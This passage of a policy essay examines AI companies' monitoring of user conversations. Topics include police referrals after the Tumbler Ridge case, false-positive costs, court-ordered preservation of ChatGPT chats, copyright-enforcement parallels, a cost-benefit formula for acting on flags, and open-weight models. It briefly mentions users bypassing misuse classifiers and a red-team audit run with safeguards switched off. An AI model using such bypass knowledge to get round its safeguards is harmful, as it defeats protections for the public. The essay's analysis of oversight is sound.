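Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, still favours a narrow duty for AI companies. Therapists must break a professional confidence to warn someone, while AI companies have weaker obligations of secrecy, so Lior thinks it would be easier to justify requiring them to give warnings. Their obligations are weaker under present law, but Lior may underrate how much privacy users expect. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages partly because they think nobody else will see what they write.

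The plaintiffs' strongest fact is that OpenAI's system flagged the account and people read the conversations, so the company can't claim that it missed the warning among billions of messages. In another case that Lior discusses, Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide and his father is suing Google, alleging that its systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

British Columbia also says that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and "assumed the risk" when it decided to stay silent. American courts sometimes hold people liable if they volunteer to protect others and do it carelessly. But the courts usually ask whether the effort made matters worse or whether anyone relied on it, and people in Tumbler Ridge couldn't have relied on OpenAI's monitoring because they didn't know about it.

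### Why a duty can punish looking

If a company is liable only for threats it knows about, it can reduce its legal risk by detecting fewer of them. It could employ fewer reviewers, or set its classifiers to flag only the most explicit plans. Senator Ron Wyden raised this objection in 2015 to a bill that would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity they learned of. Companies could have avoided the duty to report by not looking for such activity. Congress dropped the requirement.

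Lior expects that courts would not accept deliberate ignorance from a company that knows its product has played a part in earlier deaths. But a court that holds a company responsible for what it should have known in effect requires it to search. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that means scanning everyone's conversations more closely and keeping them longer. Lior warns that governments could then obtain and misuse what the companies collect.

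An AI company that monitors its users' conversations has a reason to report too many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report costs the company $500 in staff time, and that failing to report someone who later kills people costs it $50 million in damages. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 100,000. At that threshold, the company would report 99,999 harmless people for every attacker, and the police would have to visit them at no cost to the company. Websites remove doubtful uploads for the same reason, but a user can eventually get a video restored, while a police visit can't be undone.

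A better rule would judge how the company made its decision as well as the outcome. A company would not be liable merely for guessing wrong if it had a serious flag reviewed promptly by trained people, consulted an expert on violence and recorded its reasons. It would be liable if it ignored its reviewers for commercial reasons. Under such a rule, the case would centre on the June 2025 discussions at OpenAI, which are the part the public knows least about.

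### OpenAI's new rules and a single number

OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed the company to report users to the police if human moderators found an imminent threat to others. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* adds that the company did not automatically refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

The company later loosened this test, and a user can now meet it without naming a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

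She wrote that OpenAI had begun revising these criteria "several months" earlier, which was probably before the shooting. She did not say whether the company had also re-examined accounts it had already banned. That would have been a fairly small job compared with scanning new conversations, and it might have led someone to look at the June case again.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about 15 a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in February. Referrals are so rare relative to the number of users that they are clearly not automatic.

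The number doesn't show whether the reports were right. OpenAI did not disclose how many flags its staff reviewed to produce the 200 reports, which countries received them, or how many led to an arrest, a charge or an apology. The system would be remarkably accurate if 150 of the reports stopped real plots. If only five did, it might still be worth having, but 195 people would have had their names passed to the police for no good reason. Even knowing how many reports were right would not show how many dangerous users the company missed.

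OpenAI is more open about the requests that governments send to it. OpenAI published how often it handed over data in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of requests for the following six months:

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | Of these, data disclosed | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 224 | 146 | 620 |
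| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

A similar table for the company's own reports to the police would list flags reviewed, cases escalated, reports made and what the police found. The last column would have gaps because police forces do not always tell a company what happened. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report early in 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

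OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the child.

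That report may have saved a boy's life, but the farmer's lawyer says that the farmer is not guilty and that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether he had brought up violence himself or was responding to something the chatbot had written. A company that reports a conversation should hand over both sides of it.

Anthropic's best-documented reports to the authorities concern child-abuse material and hacking. In November 2025, the company said it had worked with the authorities after finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share personal data with the authorities to protect people's safety. The company can therefore report a user who seems violent, but the policy doesn't specify what would lead it to do so.

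### What the law already requires

The United States and Canada require internet companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. American law expressly does not require them to search for it, but many do, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. The duty works fairly well because the images are illegal in themselves and software can match many of them to known files. A description of a shooting, however, is usually lawful and may have been written by a novelist.

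Planned violence is harder to define, and the laws that come closest to covering it don't create a general duty to report it. A California law of 2025 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But it covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so one user's plan to attack a school would not normally count. Canada's federal privacy act allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The company must promptly notify the person whose information it disclosed in writing.

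The European Union has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which since 2024 has required hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law was written with websites that store users' posts in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### What a report could prevent

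People who plan attacks often tell someone beforehand. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Friends and classmates often kept quiet. Some attackers will now confide in a chatbot instead, and the company that runs it may then be the only one able to report the plan.

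An AI company also sees only part of a user's life. It can't find out whether the user owns a gun, has threatened a former partner or has just lost a job. The police can check some of this, and may already have a file on the user that the conversation would help complete. A threat that seems vague to a company reviewer may seem urgent to an officer who has visited the user's home.

Closing a user's account is a poor substitute for reporting them to the police. The company can no longer see what the person is doing on its service, and the danger to other people is not reduced. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. A company that considers someone too dangerous to have an account should at least have to explain a decision not to tell anyone else.

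None of this requires companies to report every doubtful case. The Secret Service study worked backwards from attacks, so it can't show how many teenagers say similar things and never hurt anyone, which a reviewer needs to know.

### What a mistaken report costs

Users lose privacy before anyone calls the police, when company staff read their flagged conversations. OpenAI limits which staff can see these conversations and requires them to keep what they read confidential. Even so, a stranger may read about a user's violent marriage or suicidal thoughts because a classifier wrongly flagged the conversation as a threat, and the user may never find out.

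In 2021 Google mistakenly reported a father in San Francisco for child abuse. He had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, and a human reviewer missed the mistake because the reviewer did not know about the nurse's request. Google closed the father's account, and the police obtained a warrant for his emails, searches and location history. They concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

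Schools provide some of the few figures on how accurate such warnings are. Many American districts use software called Gaggle, which scans students' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. A precision of about a third is much better than a crude detector would achieve on ordinary conversations. It may be good enough to prompt a quiet word with a school counsellor, but it is far too low to justify police visits. In Tennessee, officers arrested and strip-searched a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that such software had detected.

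AI companies face a similar problem in telling real threats from fiction and distress. A crime writer may spend weeks discussing a murder with ChatGPT, and a frightened teenager may describe violent thoughts because they want the thoughts to stop. Sending armed officers to the teenager can make the situation more dangerous. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, according to a count by The Washington Post.

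Fear of being reported may also stop people from asking for help. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states before and after they required therapists to warn about dangerous patients, and estimated that these laws had raised homicides by about 5%. Some dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have become reluctant to treat them. This is a single study of a rare crime, states that adopted the rule may have differed in other ways, and chatbots are not therapists. Still, the result is a serious reason to doubt that more reports must mean fewer deaths.

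Companies have gentler options for many of these cases. OpenAI can notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in the spring it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact. Telling a relative isn't always safe, particularly if the relative is the target. But for a user who threatens only themselves, a call from a relative will usually be better than a visit from the police.

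### How a copyright suit reached private chats

Companies can report only what is in the records they keep, and other people can demand those records too. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper wanted users' conversations as evidence because they might show ChatGPT reproducing its journalism. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The Times and other publishers argued that this destroyed evidence, and that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

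On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output data it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, along with most use by outside developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. Hundreds of millions of people had their deleted conversations kept because of a lawsuit they had no part in. One user tried to intervene and called the order mass surveillance. Wang rejected this because the order required OpenAI to keep records for a lawsuit and did not give them to the government.

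OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Wang approved in October. The publishers could still seek evidence from the data already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

By then the dispute had moved on to which conversations the publishers could see. They had originally wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing names and other identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

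The publishers reasonably wanted the irrelevant conversations, because they cannot measure how often ChatGPT copies news articles without knowing how many conversations contain no copying. They had little reason to let the defendant choose the evidence. The judges also relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order limiting who could read the sample. These safeguards protect users, much as disguising the viewing records that YouTube gave Viacom did, but someone who tells a chatbot about a rare disease, a small town and a divorce may be recognisable without a name.

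Stein also reasoned that ChatGPT's users had chosen to give their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose telephones the government secretly taps. That distinction is correct in law, but it leaves users with little protection beyond a company's willingness to fight for them in court. OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting to keep both the 20 million conversations and the Tumbler Ridge logs private, and it lost in court both times.

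## What the cases share and where they differ

The parties that wanted these systems seldom bear most of the harm when the systems make errors, and independent measurements of those errors are rare.

| System | Who wanted it | Who pays for errors | Best evidence on errors | Who gets round it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Film studios | Disc owners with a lawful use | No measured rate | Anyone with free software | Exemptions every three years |
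| Licence checks | Software makers | Customers | One fault affecting fewer than 12,000 Windows systems | Hackers, and people who download their cracks | Customer support |
| Takedown notices | Copyright owners, later victims of image abuse | People whose posts disappear | 4.2% of sampled requests clearly named the wrong material | Foreign sites that ignore notices | Counter-notice for copyright, none required for intimate images |
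| Content ID | YouTube, under pressure from labels and studios | Uploaders | An audit with known answers | Uploaders who alter copies | Dispute, judged first by the claimant |
| Gun-blocking printers | Gun-control groups | Printer owners | None | People who build or modify printers | None in California's act |
| Chip location checks | Members of Congress | Chip owners and exporters | Little field data | Smugglers who keep chips offline | Inspection |
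| Misuse classifiers | AI companies | Scientists and security testers | Fallback rates that mix right and wrong flags | People who disguise their requests | Feedback, with no promised ruling |
| Reports to the police | AI companies, under pressure from victims' families | The person reported | A count of reports without outcomes | Banned users who return | None before the police act |

Critics of AI monitoring often expect it to have the same problems as copyright enforcement: bad incentives, frequent errors, easy evasion and expansion to new uses. The evidence supports some of these expectations much better than others.

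### Who gains from a flag

A copyright owner can earn money even from a wrong claim, while an AI company that refuses a harmless question may lose the customer. If only these incentives mattered, AI companies would flag too little, and copyright would be a poor precedent.

Liability can reverse this. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge because it did not call the police about one account, while nobody has much reason to sue over a needless fallback. Governments can have the same effect, as when an export order took Fable 5 off the market after a single reported bypass. Companies also act to protect themselves, as Anthropic does with its distillation classifier.

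A company may also act before any court finds it liable, as YouTube did with Content ID. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) gives the example of eBay, which had no legal protection from such liability and chose to limit the harm. The article concludes that whether such protection covers OpenAI is not the important question.

AI companies will probably also monitor more than the law requires. But a company that builds a system to satisfy plaintiffs and legislators will concentrate on the failures those people can see. They will hear about a missed attack in the news, but not about a toxicologist who gives up on a question. The pressure to flag too much therefore carries over from copyright, though mainly in subjects that attract lawsuits and regulators, such as weapons, hacking and violence.

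### Known works and unknown intentions

AI misuse can depend on the user's intention, and nobody can supply a reference file for that as a rights holder can for a song. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. If a bank and a fraudster would send the same words, no classifier that reads only the words can tell the two senders apart.

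Copyright law also depends on context, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) observes that filters such as Content ID are supposed to allow for fair use and similar exceptions but often fail to. The Content ID audit showed that recognising the work was the easy part of copyright enforcement. Monitoring AI misuse mostly has no equivalent easy step, except for known images of child abuse.

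Mistakes about intent are also harder to count than mistakes about music, because an auditor can establish the music's legal status in advance. Investigators who read a suspicious conversation may never learn what the user meant to do, and Anthropic closed the bird flu researchers' accounts without deciding what they intended. An outsider can still measure whether a classifier follows its written rules, because experts can agree on what a user requested, but estimates of how many flagged people were dangerous will always be partly guesswork.

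### What a successful evasion is worth

DeCSS could decrypt every disc the studios had already sold, whereas a method of bypassing a hosted classifier works only until the company retrains the classifier, as Anthropic did after the Fable bypass. An attacker also needs an account, leaves a record and never gets a copy of the model.

Denuvo is a closer parallel to AI safeguards than DVD copy protection is, because its makers could update it between games and publishers used it mainly to delay piracy. But an AI company cannot take back a dangerous answer, and an attacker may need only one. Determined people get past both copy protection and the safeguards on hosted AI models, but the operator of a hosted model has a much better chance of noticing and repairing the gap, which helps most against attacks that take many steps.

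### Which systems spread

Erickson and Mulligan predicted in 2004 that controls built for copyright would spread to other policies, and in several cases they did. Companies used section 1201 against makers of toner chips and garage door remotes, and Reddit is now using it against an AI search company. Businesses used copyright takedown notices against rivals, and Congress adapted the notices for intimate images. YouTube extended the design of Content ID to faces and voices, and software suppliers used licence data to find sales leads.

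Other controls did not spread. DVD encryption never protected much besides discs, and the attempts to require copy protection in computers and television receivers failed. Banknote detection has stayed close to its original purpose for more than twenty years. The printer and chip rules are too new to judge.

The controls that spread to new uses were general, such as a broadly worded statute, a complaint procedure or a store of records. A misuse classifier is also general, since a company can change what it blocks by rewriting the rules and retraining it. Anthropic already uses the technique to protect its own business as well as the public, and publishers suing OpenAI over copyright obtained conversations that users had typed for other reasons. Expansion to new uses is therefore the lesson from copyright that applies most clearly to AI. Such expansion isn't always bad, since victims of image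 abuse needed a faster remedy than copyright gave them.

A takedown procedure works badly for a rule about what people do with a file after they download it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) considers websites that host AI models for download. A host that receives a copyright complaint can compare the upload with the original work. But many AI licences forbid certain uses of a model, and those uses take place on other people's computers, where the host can't see them.

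### When a flag justifies acting

How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what happens next. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, and H the average harm that a truly dangerous case causes if nobody acts. Let e be the share of that harm that acting prevents, and C the cost of acting on a wrong flag. A correct flag saves eH and a wrong one costs C, so acting is worthwhile on average when

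p × eH > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + eH) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + eH)

For a large batch of similar flags, p is simply their precision. The figures below are invented:

| | Copied song, claim | Pathogen query, fallback | Pathogen query, police report | Pathogen query, fallback that prevents almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | $1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
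| e | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.001% |
| C | $2 | $10 | $20,000 | $10 |
| Flags that must be right | 80% | 0.002% | 3.8% | 50% |

Suppose the song's owner loses a dollar to an infringing upload, a correct claim recovers half of it, and a wrong claim costs the uploader two dollars in income and time. Claiming is then justified only if at least four claims in five are correct. For the pathogen, suppose that one dangerous query in 10,000 leads to an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the average harm per dangerous query is $1 million. If a correct flag prevents half of that harm and a needless fallback costs a biologist $10 worth of time, the company can justify about 50,000 false positives for every correct flag.

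The same query can justify one response but not another. If one flag in 1,000 is right, a fallback is easily worthwhile but a police report isn't, because a needless police visit does much more harm. Reviewers would have to raise the share of correct flags to about one in 26 before a report was worthwhile.

If a control prevents nothing, no uncertain flag is worth acting on, however large H is. The required precision approaches 100% as e approaches zero. In the Fable bypass, for example, weaker models found the same software flaws, so blocking that request on Fable alone would have prevented very little.

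The formula has a weakness that favours people who want more control. Nobody can observe H for an attack that has not happened, and someone who guesses ten times higher gets a threshold almost ten times lower. The argument should therefore concentrate on e and C, which are easier to study. C should include the student who stops asking questions as well as the minutes lost. Some burdens, such as storing everyone's conversations for 30 days, don't depend on flags. These must be subtracted from the monitoring programme's total benefit, and they can outweigh it even if each flag passes the test.

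### What open-weight models leave to prevent

The value of e depends largely on what people do after a hosted model refuses their request. If they can get equally good help from an open-weight model, the refusal achieves little.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding the first closed model to match each open one on a general index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

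These indexes may overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. General ability is also an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published by the British and American government testing institutes in July 2026, reported that Moonshot's previous model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

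The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The models' refusals barely impeded the tests. A long simulated attack also cost less with open-weight models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

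According to Raschka's figures, within five months of Fable 5's launch anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with a higher general score. Few people can run it at home, because it has about 2.8 trillion parameters and even a compressed copy that uses half a byte for each needs 1.4 terabytes. But a criminal group could rent suitable machines, and a government would have its own. Monitoring a hosted model therefore still stops some casual users after open models catch up, but it is much less effective against the groups that could cause the most harm.

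### What developers remove before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add a working filter later, so it has to limit the model beforehand. Moonshot left out security-related data at two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model picked up its hacking ability from security material mixed into its broader training, though nobody had set out to teach it.

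Moonshot tested how well the released model and a version trained on unfiltered data could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81.0%. Filtering therefore had a real but modest effect, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so further training added far more hacking ability than the filter removed.

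Moonshot also has a rule for future releases. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If other developers followed this rule, hosted models would always have some abilities that nobody could download, so monitoring them would still prevent some misuse. But the permitted level rises whenever a closed company releases a stronger model, so the rule only keeps dangerous abilities from appearing first in downloadable models and doesn't limit how dangerous those models can eventually become.

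Removing data may work better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Models that work directly with genetic and protein sequences are a harder case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for them. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that models may retain useful signals about viruses even without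 further training.

Filtering has a large advantage over a misuse classifier because it doesn't require reading anyone's conversations. But it withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from terrorists, and the researchers have no way to apply for access.

Before publishing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained its open model gpt-oss in 2025 to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "high" level of biological risk. This is the right kind of test for estimating e because it compares what an attacker could do with the release to what was already possible without it.

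### What researchers say for and against monitoring

AISI sets out the best practical case for keeping control of a model. A company that hosts its model can detect misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest hosted models to fix software before attackers get similar help. On this view, monitoring that works for only a few months is still valuable, provided defenders use the time.

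Other researchers doubt that restriction should be the main strategy. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to put more effort into reducing the damage from widely available AI abilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose control took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Control was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. A model that people can copy has no comparable bottleneck, although the chips used to train it might provide one for a while.

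In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first demonstration of an ability and its spread to everyone. She calls this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. But her argument also supports some monitoring, because there is hardly any buffer if a company offers a dangerous ability to the whole public on the first day. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how long controls should last, and the arithmetic supports controls that expire. A company should have to justify a wide safety margin again once an open-weight model can do the same thing.

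Some objections don't depend on whether monitoring works. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, argues that aggressive automated enforcement took away users' power to judge what was appropriate in context. Its experiments suggested that the system relied on a second AI model, not on the lists of forbidden words that users believed in 2022 it was using. Users therefore risked suspension under rules they could not identify. This is a strong objection to closing accounts but a weaker one to a visible fallback, which lets the user carry on.

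### Which remedies have worked

Outside audits have the best record in copyright. Researchers exposed the false notices to printers, the errors in takedown requests and the claims on free classical music, none of which company statistics had clearly shown. Audits can also work for AI. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's model with its separate biology classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

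Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the testers showed that a second layer of protection was missing, not that the system had no protection. They also had OpenAI's permission. The people who audited Content ID and the file-sharing notices did not need a company's help, and they could look for harmless material that the system had wrongly flagged. An AI audit that the company controls may never include that check.

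Published figures have helped less, mainly because companies choose what to count. YouTube's figures, for example, leave out wrong claims that nobody disputed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found little sign that AI companies would share enforcement data. Companies have since published counts of bans and police referrals, which is progress, but neither count is an error rate. A company could have experts recheck a random sample of its flags to estimate what share are correct. Random sampling works badly for measuring missed dangers, so testers have to send dangerous requests themselves. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none.

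Appeals help the people who use them, but few do, on YouTube or elsewhere. Anthropic received appeals for only about 3.5% of the accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. Judging by the copyright record, an appeal needs a deadline, a judge other than the accuser and no penalty for an honest mistake. It can then lower C, the harm from a wrong flag, for someone who has lost an account. Careful review has to come before any report to the police, because an appeal can't lower C for someone they have already visited.

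Research exemptions have a poor record. They expire, they don't cover tools, and researchers still delayed a warning about Sony BMG's discs for fear of section 1201. Exemptions would help AI researchers even less, because they don't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Henderson and Lemley cite the chilling effect on honest research as one reason for courts not to enforce AI terms of use. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would help these researchers more than another exemption would.

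Penalties for false claims have achieved the least, because someone who sends millions of automated notices can usually say they did not know a particular notice was false. Most AI flags involve no outside accuser to penalize. Penalties would make sense for people who lie to get an intimate image removed or someone else's account closed. Fining AI companies for every mistaken report to the police would discourage them from reporting, so it would be better to penalize only a company that gives the police a user's name without having a person read the conversation.
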